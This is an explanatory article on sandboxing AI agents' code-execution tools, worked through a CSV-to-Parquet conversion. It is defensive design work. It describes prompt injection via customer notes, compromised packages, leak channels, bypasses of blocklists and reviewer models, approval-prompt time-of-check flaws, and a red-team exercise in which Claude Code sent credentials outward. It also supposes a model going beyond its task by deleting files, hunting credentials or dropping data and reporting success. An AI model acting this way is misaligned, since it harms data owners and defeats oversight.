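# Sandboxing code-execution tools for AI agents, with a CSV-to-Parquet conversion as the working example

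## What is a code-execution tool, and why does it need a sandbox?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. Many agents have a code-execution tool, an interface through which the agent submits code, usually Python, and gets back the printed output and any files the code made. The agent can use it to analyse a spreadsheet, draw a chart or convert a file. The code may not have been read by anyone before it runs, so developers run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, write and connect to, and what computing resources it can use.

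Sandboxes differ in what they limit. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, the company's tool runs Python in a virtual machine with 1 GB of memory unless the developer pays for more. The container described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has no internet access, so code can use only the libraries Anthropic preinstalled.

An agent could in principle read the data and type out the converted version without running any code, but this tends to introduce errors. In *Toolchaining*, Ram Mohan, Denton and Mishra (2025) describe how their team at the data company Scale AI tried to clean up a messy collection of exam questions and answers. Models that passed the data from one tool to the next altered formats, inserted stray characters and lost information. Results were much better when the model wrote a plan and software applied it to the data. Scripts that took an engineer a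 week still did best, by a small margin. The test covered only one dataset, and another language model judged the results. A model with a Python interpreter but none of the engineers' helper functions did slightly worse overall, yet it wrote a formatter for a type of question that the engineers had missed. This supports letting an agent write arbitrary code. A fixed, trusted conversion function would be safer, but it handles only the jobs that somebody foresaw.

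### The working example

A shop keeps its orders in orders.csv, a 2 GB file with 12 million rows. The analysts want it converted to Parquet, another file format. The shop, the figures and the values below are illustrative.

| Column | Contents | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| order_id | order number | 10482213 |
| customer_email | customer's address | j.doe@example.com |
| postcode | delivery postcode | 02139 |
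| referrer_id | 16 digits, sometimes blank | 9100000000000001 |
| amount | price paid | 49.90 |
| note | free text typed by the customer | Please ring twice |

A CSV file is plain text in which each record starts on a new line, commas separate the fields, and the first line may give the column names. Shafranovich (2005), in *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files*, wrote down the rules that most programs seemed to follow, since nobody had formally documented the format. The file doesn't record whether a column holds numbers or text, so the program that reads it has to guess unless the user specifies the types. Fields in quotation marks may contain commas and line breaks, so one customer's note can run over several lines, and the number of lines may not match the number of orders. Numbers also tend to take more space as text than in binary. *ParquetDB* (2025), a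 paper on a Python database that uses Parquet files, gives the example of 127, which takes three bytes as text and one as a binary number.

Parquet arranges the same table by column. The file divides the rows into groups and stores each column's values together within each group. Every column has a declared type, such as a 64-bit integer or a string. Metadata at the end of the file holds the schema (the list of columns and types) and the position of each piece of each column. According to Apache Parquet's *Documentation*, a program reads this metadata first and then fetches only the columns it needs, so an analyst who wants the sum of all amounts can skip the notes. The format also allows a different compression method for each column. People convert to Parquet because the files are usually smaller, queries run faster and the types stay fixed. But those types come from a person's choice or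 a default setting, and a wrong type will also stay in the file.

### One request, from user to file

The user asks the agent to convert orders.csv to Parquet. The agent's software builds a list of messages containing the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The software sends the list to the model, looks for a tool call in the reply, runs the tool, appends the result to the list, and sends the longer list back. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or after a set number of rounds.

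In the working example the first model call is the planner, which writes the list of steps, including any code. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe plans in a structured notation such as JSON, which software can act on directly. The orders job needs only one step. In a form close to the one that Ram Mohan and colleagues used, it looks like this:

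```json
{
  "name": "convert_orders",
  "action": "run_python",
  "params": {
    "code": "convert.py",
    "input": "orders.csv",
    "output": "orders.parquet"
  }
}
```

The planner's first draft of convert.py uses pandas, a widely used Python library for tables:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
df.to_parquet("orders.parquet")
```

The `read_csv` line loads the whole file into memory and infers a type for each column. The `to_parquet` line writes the table to a Parquet file and compresses it with a method called snappy by default, according to the pandas documentation.

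Before the step runs, it goes through the policy gate, where software or a person allows, changes or refuses it. The gate compares the step with a permission manifest, a written list of the files, network destinations, credentials, packages and resources that this one step may use. Del Rosario and colleagues assign plan checking to a "verifier", which might be a human expert, a second model, a set of rules or a program that analyses code without running it.

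An approved step goes to the executor, which runs it and returns the result. Del Rosario and colleagues allow the executor to be either ordinary software or a small language model. Here it is ordinary software and makes no choices. The executor copies orders.csv into the sandbox, submits convert.py through the code-execution tool and waits for the result.

The result has a fixed form. In Anthropic's tool, it contains the printed output, the error messages, a return code that is zero on success, and an identifier for each file the code left in a designated output directory. Files anywhere else stay in the container. The executor collects orders.parquet, and the printed text joins the message list, where the model reads it. If the code failed, the model can write and run a new version. OpenAI advertises a model that keeps rewriting and running its code until it succeeds. Every rewrite is new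 code, so a check applied only to the first version misses the later ones.

### Four ways the code can go wrong

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists three kinds of security violation: unauthorized people read information, change it, or block authorized users' access to it. All three kinds of damage can happen to the orders file, and some of it can happen without an intruder.

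The draft above contains an honest mistake. If every postcode consists of digits, pandas reads the column as numbers and turns 02139 into 2139. The damage to referrer_id is harder to spot. Some of its values are blank, and the default pandas integer type cannot mark a missing value, so pandas uses 64-bit floating-point numbers instead. With 53 bits of precision, these represent every whole number exactly up to 2^53 (9,007,199,254,740,992), but only the even ones from there to the largest 16-digit number. So 9100000000000001 becomes 9100000000000000, which may belong to a different referrer. If the identifiers were spread evenly over all 16-digit numbers, about one in eighteen would change. That would be easy to miss in a glance at the first rows, and the code would still finish with a return code of zero.

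It would do so only on a machine with enough memory, since a 2 GB file of mostly text will not fit in OpenAI's default 1 GB. A mistake in the output path could also overwrite the original orders.csv, and then nobody could repair the identifiers.

Prompt injection is text in data that a model reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. Any customer who places an order can type a note, and that note may end up in front of the model. Pandas treats the note as a string, so its meaning has no effect there. The danger starts when the note enters the message list, perhaps because the planner asked to see a few sample rows or because an error message quoted the row that caused the error. Shafranovich wrote in 2005 that CSV files contain "passive text data that should not pose any risks", with exceptions for data that exploits bugs in the reading program and for private information. That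 was a fair description when only spreadsheets and conversion programs read the files.

Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. They also consider making models resistant to this kind of manipulation infeasible for the foreseeable future. Their agents were personal assistants with access to email, calendars and shell commands, which exposes them to far more than a conversion job would, but the same mixing occurs wherever tool output returns to the model alongside its instructions. An attacker who succeeds can influence the code and could use it to do anything the sandbox permits, such as changing the amounts or sending the customers' addresses over the network. The altered code may not look alarming. The pandas documentation says that `read_csv` accepts a web address in place of a file name, so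 changing one string turns a file read into a network request.

A compromised package is a library to which someone has secretly added harmful code. The three-line draft depends on a lot of other people's software. `to_parquet`, for example, uses a separate library, pyarrow or fastparquet, to write the file, and Python runs a library's code with the same permissions as the script that imports it. Even if a reviewer read every line of convert.py and found nothing wrong, harmful code in a library could read whatever the step can read and alter the Parquet file as it writes it. Add-ons for AI agents have a similar problem. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A container without internet access, like Anthropic's, prevents the agent from fetching a bad package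 in the middle of a job, but it doesn't protect against one that was already installed.

A model can also go beyond its task with no attacker involved. Suppose the conversion runs out of memory. A good response is to read the file in chunks, which `read_csv` supports. But to finish the job, a model might also delete other files to make room, look for credentials to a larger machine, or drop the note column and report success. The retry loop allows many attempts, and each error message reveals more about the limits. The harm depends on what the model's code can access, which may include neighbouring files and any account whose password is stored on the same disk.

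A sandbox that blocks access to the shop's customer database does so whether the attempt results from a typo, a customer's note, a package or a model that goes beyond its task. Pirch and colleagues compare this with an operating system, whose core enforces file permissions even when someone has tricked the user. Written instructions to the model ("never open other files") are weaker, because the model has to apply them and later text can override them. In July 2026, an attack on the dataset workers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, showed that the threat is a practical one for machines that process other people's data. But a sandbox cannot stop code from writing wrong values to a file it is allowed to change, and only a check of the output can catch them.

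### Least privilege and the confinement problem

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is one of two ideas from the 1970s that underlie most of the design. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. The conversion should therefore have permission only to read one file and write another, with no access to the network or stored passwords. Del Rosario and colleagues apply the principle to each step of a task. In their example, an agent calculates a total and then emails it, and it should not have access to the email tool during the calculation.

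Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with a principle they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, that access should be refused unless it is permitted. A list of what is permitted, with everything else refused, is now called an allowlist. They argued that mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice, because the job fails if the list leaves out something it needs, whereas the job still appears to work if a list of forbidden things leaves out something dangerous.

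Least privilege doesn't fully protect the orders file, however. The conversion has to read customer_email because the column belongs in the output, so restricting permissions can't keep the addresses from the code. The risk then depends on where the code can send them.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) addresses this question. A customer runs a service, which is a program that someone else owns, on confidential data. The service may harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The altered referrer identifiers suggest that Lampson was a little optimistic about bad work, because someone has to compare the files to find the errors. In the working example, the user is the customer and convert.py is the service. The owner is anyone who managed to shape the code, such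 as the writer of a note or a package.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels carry information that the service is supposed to send, such as a bill, but the figures in the bill could also encode other data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, one program can signal to another by varying how heavily it loads the machine, because the second program can detect the slowdown. In the orders job, the Parquet file and the printed output are legitimate channels, the running time is a possible covert channel, and a container that outlives the job is a storage channel. Lampson required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, while Anthropic allows later requests to reuse a container,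 including its files, for up to 30 days after its creation. Reusing a container is convenient within one user's project, but it is a poor idea for jobs that should not share data.

Total isolation, under which the program may call no other program, would close every route for leaks. Lampson called this rule impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry a signal. A workable version lets a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts, and the trusted programs must guard against every leak. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and sandboxes with supposedly closed networks have leaked data. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested just limiting how much a covert channel can carry. Printed output can be limited in the same way.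 A 500-character cap on what convert.py prints would still let a few email addresses through on each run, but not 12 million rows of them.

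## What permissions does a CSV-to-Parquet conversion need?

The conversion reads one file and writes another. It has to load Python and a library that can write Parquet, and it needs some memory, time and disk space. A least-privilege manifest allows only these things.

The code has no reason to change orders.csv, so the sandbox makes the file read-only. A mistake in the output path then can't destroy the original. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents find and analyse data among hundreds of files, also makes its data directories read-only, partly because an agent could otherwise get around a task by editing the data. Python can't start with access to orders.csv alone, because it must also read its interpreter and libraries, so these go on the manifest as a second read-only item.

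The code writes its output to a single directory. That directory is empty when the code starts, so it has no existing files to overwrite or leftovers from another job. If the first attempt fails, the second gets a new directory, because the executor might otherwise collect a half-written orders.parquet from the first.

The job needs only one package, PyArrow, the Python library of the Apache Arrow project. Calling it directly, without pandas, leaves one fewer package that someone could have compromised. The operator installs a fixed version in advance. Zhang and colleagues also preinstall PyArrow, but they let agents add any other package. That suits open-ended analysis, but installing a package normally requires a network connection and brings in code that nobody has checked.

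Both files are local once the job starts, so the conversion gets no network access and no credentials. It also inherits no environment variables, which are named text values that a program normally passes to every program it starts. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. If the executor passed its variables to convert.py, the script could read any keys in them without opening a file.

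*GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox with nearly the same access rules. Its agent forecasts a person's blood glucose by writing and running Python over that person's health records. Each program gets one read-only input file, a private working directory and an empty network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process a network with nothing on it. The software clears all environment variables, then sets a few fixed ones, such as the path where the system looks for programs. Rules that stop a leak can also stop an agent from looking up the answers. The *GlucoAgent* sandbox was designed partly to keep the agent from finding the glucose values it was supposed to predict, and *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) gives the same reason for disabling the network in its own sandbox.

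### Sizing the limits

Memory use depends mostly on how the script reads the file, and the draft script loads it all at once. With 12 million rows in 2 GB, an average row is 167 bytes long. Suppose 132 of those bytes are text in the email, postcode and note columns. In a compact memory layout, each row takes 132 bytes for the text, plus 8 bytes for each of the three text columns to record where the value starts and 8 bytes for each of the three number columns. That makes 180 bytes per row, or about 2.2 GB for the whole table.

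Older versions of pandas need more memory because they store every piece of text as a separate Python object. This adds nearly 60 bytes of overhead per value, which brings the table to about 4 GB. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026) describes the old method as often inefficient and introduces a dedicated text type, which uses PyArrow if it is installed. Bato, in *Pandas 3.0's PyArrow String Revolution*, measured an average memory saving of 51.8%. That is only one developer's benchmark, but the estimates here give a similar figure (45%). Pandas may also hold a second copy of much of the table while assembling or writing it, so 8 GB would be a cautious limit for the draft script.

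The alternative is to read in batches. PyArrow's `open_csv` function returns a small part of the file at a time, and its `ParquetWriter` adds each part to the same Parquet file:

```python
import pyarrow as pa
import pyarrow.csv as csv
import pyarrow.parquet as pq

reader = csv.open_csv(
    "/input/orders.csv",
    parse_options=csv.ParseOptions(newlines_in_values=True),
    convert_options=csv.ConvertOptions(column_types=TYPES),
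)

with pq.ParquetWriter("/output/orders.parquet", reader.schema) as writer:
    held, rows = [], 0
    for batch in reader:
        held.append(batch)
        rows += batch.num_rows
        if rows >= 400_000:
            writer.write_table(pa.Table.from_batches(held))
            held, rows = [], 0
    if held:
        writer.write_table(pa.Table.from_batches(held))
```

`TYPES`, left out here, gives each column's type. It matters more in this version because the batch reader guesses the types from the first block of the file and then freezes them, according to Apache Arrow's *Reading and Writing CSV files*. The default block is 1,048,576 bytes, as Apache Arrow's *csv_read_options.Rd* shows for the R version of the library. In the orders file, that is about 6,300 rows, or 0.05% of the total. The `newlines_in_values` setting handles line breaks that customers typed in their notes.

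The script collects about 64 blocks before each write because the size of the write determines the size of the row group in the Parquet file. According to Apache Arrow's *pyarrow.parquet.ParquetWriter*, each write becomes its own row group unless it exceeds 1,048,576 rows. Writing every block as it arrived would produce about 1,900 tiny groups. Small groups add metadata and may compress worse, according to Apache Arrow's Rust documentation. Large groups use more memory because the writer has to hold a whole group before writing it out. At 400,000 rows per group, the file has 30 groups of roughly 70 MB each before compression.

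The script therefore holds about 70 MB of collected rows, and the writer holds at most about the same again. Python, PyArrow and some blocks read in advance might add 200 MB, for a total of around 350 MB. A limit of 1 GB is almost three times that. A trial run on the real file should replace these estimates. Even if they are well off, the batch version would still use much less memory than the draft script, and the saving grows with the file. For a 20 GB file, the draft script would need about ten times as much memory as before, while the batch version would need about the same. OpenAI offers hosted containers with 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory. The batch version should fit in the smallest, and the draft script would probably need the 16 GB one.

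If the script converts the CSV in batches and a bad value in row seven million stops it with an error, the `with` block still closes the Parquet file properly. The file then opens normally, even though five million orders are missing. The executor should therefore collect the file only if the return code is zero.

A time limit of 120 seconds should be enough for a 2 GB CSV file. Apache Arrow suggests expecting at least 100 MB per second per core on a fast desktop or laptop, and its batch reader always uses a single thread, so reading the file takes about 20 seconds. If encoding and compressing the output takes as long again, the job needs 40 seconds, which leaves room for a slower server.

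The disk allowance is based on the output's uncompressed size. Parquet stores a 4-byte length with each piece of text, which brings a row to 168 bytes and the file to 2.0 GB. Compression should shrink the file, but nobody knows by how much before the job runs, so the allowance is 2.5 GB. Both scripts need the same allowance as long as the batches go into one file. A script that read chunks with pandas would more likely write a separate Parquet file for each chunk and merge them at the end. The disk would hold two copies of the data during the merge, so the allowance would have to double.

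Runaway code can also start thousands of copies of itself and freeze the machine. A limit of 32 processes guards against this. A limit of one would be too strict, because PyArrow starts several threads and Linux usually counts threads towards the same limit.

### The finished manifest

| Item | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Read /input/orders.csv | The job needs no other data, and the original stays intact |
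| Software | Read the preinstalled Python and PyArrow; install nothing | The script cannot start without them, and new packages are unchecked code |
| Output | Write to /output, empty at the start | The job produces one file |
| Network | None, including name lookups | Both files are local |
| Credentials | None | Trusted software delivers and collects the files |
| Environment variables | A few fixed values, none inherited | The executor's own variables may contain keys |
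| Memory | 1 GB | About 350 MB expected |
| Time | 120 seconds | About 40 seconds expected |
| Disk | 2.5 GB in total | 2.0 GB expected without compression |
| Processor | 1 core | The batch reader uses one thread |
| Processes and threads | 32 | PyArrow needs several |
| Printed output | 500 characters | Enough for a row count or a short error message |

### Limits borrowed from other sandboxes

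A developer in a hurry might copy these settings from a published system. With GlucoAgent's, the orders job would fail in several places.

| GlucoAgent's setting | Effect on the orders job |
|---|---|
| No network, no credentials, read-only input | None |
| NumPy, SciPy, pandas, scikit-learn and statsmodels, but no PyArrow listed | The script fails on its first line |
| 8 seconds per program | At 100 MB per second, the script stops with 40% of the file read |
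| 512 MiB of address space | Loading everything fails, and batches may fail too |
| 1 MiB per written file | The script fails while writing the first row group |
| 64 open files, 32,000 bytes per output stream | None |

The memory limit is hard to judge because it applies to address space, which includes memory that a program has reserved but not used, and large libraries tend to reserve a lot. The batch version could run out at 512 MiB while using only 350 MB. A limit on memory in actual use is easier to size. The limit on written files applies to each file separately, so code can write any number of files just under 1 MiB. The manifest above instead limits the directory as a whole.

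GlucoAgent's settings are reasonable for its own task, since its typical input has 1,584 rows and it submits its forecast through a separate tool, so the files it writes are only working notes. The access rules carry over to the orders job unchanged because both jobs read one local file and need no network access. The numeric limits, however, depend on the amount of data. If they are too low, the run fails, and the model may then drop the note column to make the job fit.

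Other published limits come closer. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, allows each Python call 30 seconds and 1 GB. That is enough memory for the batch version, but the time limit would leave only about 10 seconds for writing. Zhang and colleagues allow 4 GB of memory, two cores and 600 seconds per task. The batch version fits easily, but the draft script may not, because its table takes 2.2 GB in the compact layout and a second copy would bring that to 4.3 GB.

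In Zhang and colleagues' tests under these limits, GPT-5.5's accuracy was fairly stable when the files in a task's environment totalled less than 3 GB, and fell above that. In several environments above 8 GB, it got almost nothing right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reading large files is the bottleneck, but they did not vary the memory limit, and larger environments may be harder for other reasons. Crashes, timeouts and missing packages caused only 6.5% of GPT-5.5's failures in a sample they sorted by cause. Wrong analysis code and failure to find the right file were far more common, so a higher memory limit would probably not have prevented most of these failures.

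### Who should bring the file in?

So far, orders.csv has already been in /input. If the shop keeps it in cloud storage, some component has to present a credential and download the 2 GB file. Pigment, which sells business-planning software, had to solve this problem when some customers needed its agent to analyse hundreds of thousands of rows. In *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, Blondel, Busser and Loisel compare three solutions.

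If the sandbox fetched the data from Google Cloud Storage itself, it would need internet access and a storage key, which would contradict two lines of the manifest. Such a key also often gives access to far more than one file.

A small proxy service could fetch the CSV file instead. The sandbox would send the proxy a signed URL, which is a web address with a temporary permission built in. The proxy would check that the address points to an approved storage area, download the data and stream it back. This keeps the keys away from the code, but the code still needs a network connection to the proxy, and the proxy has to safely handle requests that an attacker may have written.

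At Pigment, the trusted service that runs the agent's tools downloads the data and pushes it into the sandbox. That service already had the storage credentials and a way to push files, so the design took little work to build and added no new weakness. Blondel and colleagues describe both the proxy and the push as the most secure option. The push is better for the orders job because the input is known in advance and the sandbox doesn't need a network. A proxy makes more sense when the required data can't be known until the code runs.

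A broker is trusted software that holds the credentials and passes files in and out of a sandbox. In the orders job, the executor can double as the broker. Hosted tools can work in a similar way. For example, OpenAI's *Containers* lets a developer list the files to copy into a container when creating it. Pigment's data service returns an identifier for the stored data, along with the row count and the column names and types. A planner can write a conversion script from this information without seeing any rows, which keeps the customers' notes out of the message list.

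Pigment's sandboxes keep code and data on RAM disks, areas of memory that act as disks and vanish when the job ends, so nothing is left for the next job. This design would need adjusting for the orders file, because a RAM disk would have to hold 2 GB of input and up to 2.5 GB of output, raising the memory limit from 1 GB to 5.5 GB.

The push moves the data twice, and Blondel and colleagues measured the resulting delay. With 1,000 rows, the extra download and upload added about 0.55 seconds to the sandbox's run, in a task that took the agent around 25 seconds. With 990,000 rows in two columns, the transfer took less than a second, only 0.02 seconds more than with 500,000 rows. At these sizes, nearly all of the delay is fixed overhead.

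The orders file has twelve times as many rows, with more columns and long notes, so it will take noticeably longer to transfer. At one gigabit per second, 2 GB takes 16 seconds. Downloading the file and then pushing it would add about half a minute, unless the executor passes the data on as it arrives. The 120-second limit should start only when the file is in place, or a slow transfer could use up a quarter of it before the script reads a row.

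## How can the proposed code be checked before it runs?

The policy gate now has the planner's first draft of convert.py, the short pandas script. The plan has only one step, so checking the code also checks most of the plan. Somebody who reads only the code can suspect that pandas will damage the referrer identifiers but can't confirm it, because that depends on the values in the file.

### Text patterns

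The simplest check searches the code with regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "a line that starts with the word import". Pigment used one in its proof of concept, through the open-source library llm-sandbox. Blondel and colleagues give a sample pattern that rejects import statements, and it would reject the orders draft on its first line. Pigment wanted generated code to use pandas and NumPy, so its software added those two imports after the check.

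Each pattern came with a description, which went back to the model so it could rewrite the code. The model kept adding imports no matter how Pigment worded the prompt. Every rejection also wasted a container, because the library could run its checks only after starting one. Pigment fixed this by searching for imports before creating the container.

Pigment kept pattern checks as a quick way to reject obviously unsuitable code and relied on isolation for security. A pattern matches one way of writing an operation, and Python usually offers several. For example, code can give a module another name or choose which module to load while it runs. Each newly discovered gap needs another pattern. Lists of forbidden shell commands have the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which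 a language model proposed bypasses that were then run in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass.

Patterns also reject harmless code. A search for "http" would catch a web address typed into `read_csv`, but it would reject a comment that links to the pandas documentation. It would also miss an address that the code assembles at run time.

### The syntax tree and the import allowlist

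Before Python runs a program, it parses the text into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. In simplified form, the line that reads the file looks like this:

```
Assign to: df
  Call
    function: read_csv, from pd
    argument: the text "orders.csv"
```

A checker that works on the syntax tree ignores comments and spacing, and it can apply precise rules, such as "the first argument of `read_csv` must be the literal text /input/orders.csv". This rule rejects any web address, including one the code assembles later, because it allows only that literal text. It also rejects the draft, which gives a different path, but the planner can easily correct that.

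The tree doesn't show what kind of object `df` is, so a checker can't determine for certain what `df.to_parquet` does. *SpatialClaw* (2026) describes a spatial-reasoning agent whose code checker rejects file access it finds in the tree, then searches the code's text for methods such as `.to_csv` that the tree check may miss. Similar rules would block the orders job, because its purpose is to write a file.

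An import allowlist can be checked on the same tree. The orders manifest permits PyArrow but not pandas, so the draft fails again. This rejection is useful because the PyArrow version needs far less memory. In other jobs, the rule blocks useful work. Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis*, gave their agent 48 tasks. The model they preferred failed two, one of them because the sandbox blocked a scikit-learn import that a chart required.

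*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), from Capital One, reports the best published result for this family of checks. The system allows only listed syntax, packages and built-in functions, and a restricted interpreter enforces the list while the code runs. It blocked all 470 unsafe programs in a test set and allowed 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. CodeShield, a Meta tool that relies on patterns and other fixed rules, blocked 68% and allowed 93%. The comparison favours allowlists but overstates how well this one works, because Shinde and colleagues built their list from what the safe programs in the same test needed. Some unsafe programs also got past the tree check and stopped only when they hit a time limit.

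*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) presents a stricter version for an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent's programs may import only four standard modules and may not contain `while` loops, `with` statements or classes. Fewer than 1% of the generated programs broke these rules. The batch script for the orders file would break two of them, because it imports PyArrow and uses `with` to close the Parquet file.

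General-purpose security scanners go further. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Bandit applies security checks to a Python program's tree, while CodeQL can follow data from one function to another. In principle, CodeQL could detect customers' addresses passing from the CSV file into a network call. But most such tools raise many false alarms. On code written by language models, the findings of CodeQL and the rule-based scanner Semgrep also often differ from those of human experts.

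### What the text of the code leaves out

All these checks examine convert.py, but most of the code that runs is in other files. Blondel and colleagues point out that the internal pandas module `pandas.io.common` imports `os`, Python's module for operating-system functions. A script that is allowed to use pandas can therefore reach `os` without importing it. Switching to PyArrow doesn't remove the problem, since PyArrow includes its own clients for cloud storage.

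Importing a module also runs its top-level code. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) gives this as the reason the sandbox in its research assistant is active from the first import. The line `import pandas` looks harmless to a checker, but it runs thousands of other lines. The checker must parse convert.py as text, because importing the file to inspect it would run it outside the sandbox.

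*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing approval systems for coding agents on 102 dangerous tasks. In each task, a user asks for something routine and the agent runs a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command. Most of the six systems judge the text of the request and command. Depending on the system, 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

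The paper's own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of a container without network access, runs the command there, and records changed files, secrets the command read and attempted connections. A reviewing model then gets a short report of these effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins.

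The orders job could use this approach with little downside, because under its manifest a refused run leaves almost nothing to undo. But running the code before judging it is safe only if the sandbox contains it, which Wu and colleagues assume.

### A second model as reviewer

A model can check whether the code matches the user's request, which is hard to express as a fixed rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, including code. The software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and it removes tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. For the orders job, the reviewer would see the request and convert.py but none of the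 customers' notes. If a note had led the planner to upload the addresses, the reviewer would see an upload that the user hadn't requested.

The review has a quick first pass and a slower second look at anything the first pass flags. Anthropic tried it on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second look also let through more of the dangerous actions than the first pass alone did. The full process missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

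This kind of review also works only if the user's instructions aren't malicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's instructions would have found nothing wrong.

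### Human approval

A person who approves the step may see little of it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. For the orders job that might be `python convert.py`, and approving it approves whatever the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files.

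Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's two accounts above, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that people are careless, since most commands are probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

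Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model reviewer blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six that the model missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

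Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. People did much better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. But their job was easier than that of a developer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, of which seven were out of bounds, and they spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions.

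A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because actions that stay inside it no longer need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. That should help with fatigue, but it probably won't make people reliable reviewers of commands, since even the fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

Asking people to approve a plan instead of individual actions may help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, but they suggest that people read plans. For the orders job, the gate could show one question: "Read orders.csv, write one new Parquet file, use no network, and store postcodes as text?" An analyst at the shop may well know that some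 postcodes start with zero, but probably doesn't know whether pandas gives access to `os`.

Once someone has approved that manifest, steps within it can run without further prompts, and a request for anything more goes back to a person. But the approval has to decide in advance what is allowed. In another group of Yan's study, participants wrote standing rules beforehand, but chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer overall than people who were asked to approve each action. Rules can also be far too broad. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had written a rule allowing any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything.

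### Changes between approval and execution

Even a perfect check applies only to what the checker saw. A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw arises when something changes after the check and the system relies on the old result. OpenClaw, the open-source agent, has had several. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes how a caller could get approval to run a script and then rewrite the script before it ran. The command stayed the same, so the approval still counted. In GitLab's *GHSA-gj9q-8w99-mp8j* (2026), the change could come during the check. OpenClaw confirmed that a script was in the permitted folder and then looked it up again by its path to read it, by which time the path could lead to another file. In GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026), the working directory was reached through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another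 location, and the link could change after approval.

Claude Code had a related problem. At startup, it read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands that ran automatically. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

None of this requires an attacker. The shop may add new orders to orders.csv while the analyst is reading the approval prompt.

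| What can change | Remedy |
|---|---|
| convert.py | Record a hash of the approved code and run only code that matches it |
| orders.csv | Make a private copy, hash it, and convert the copy |
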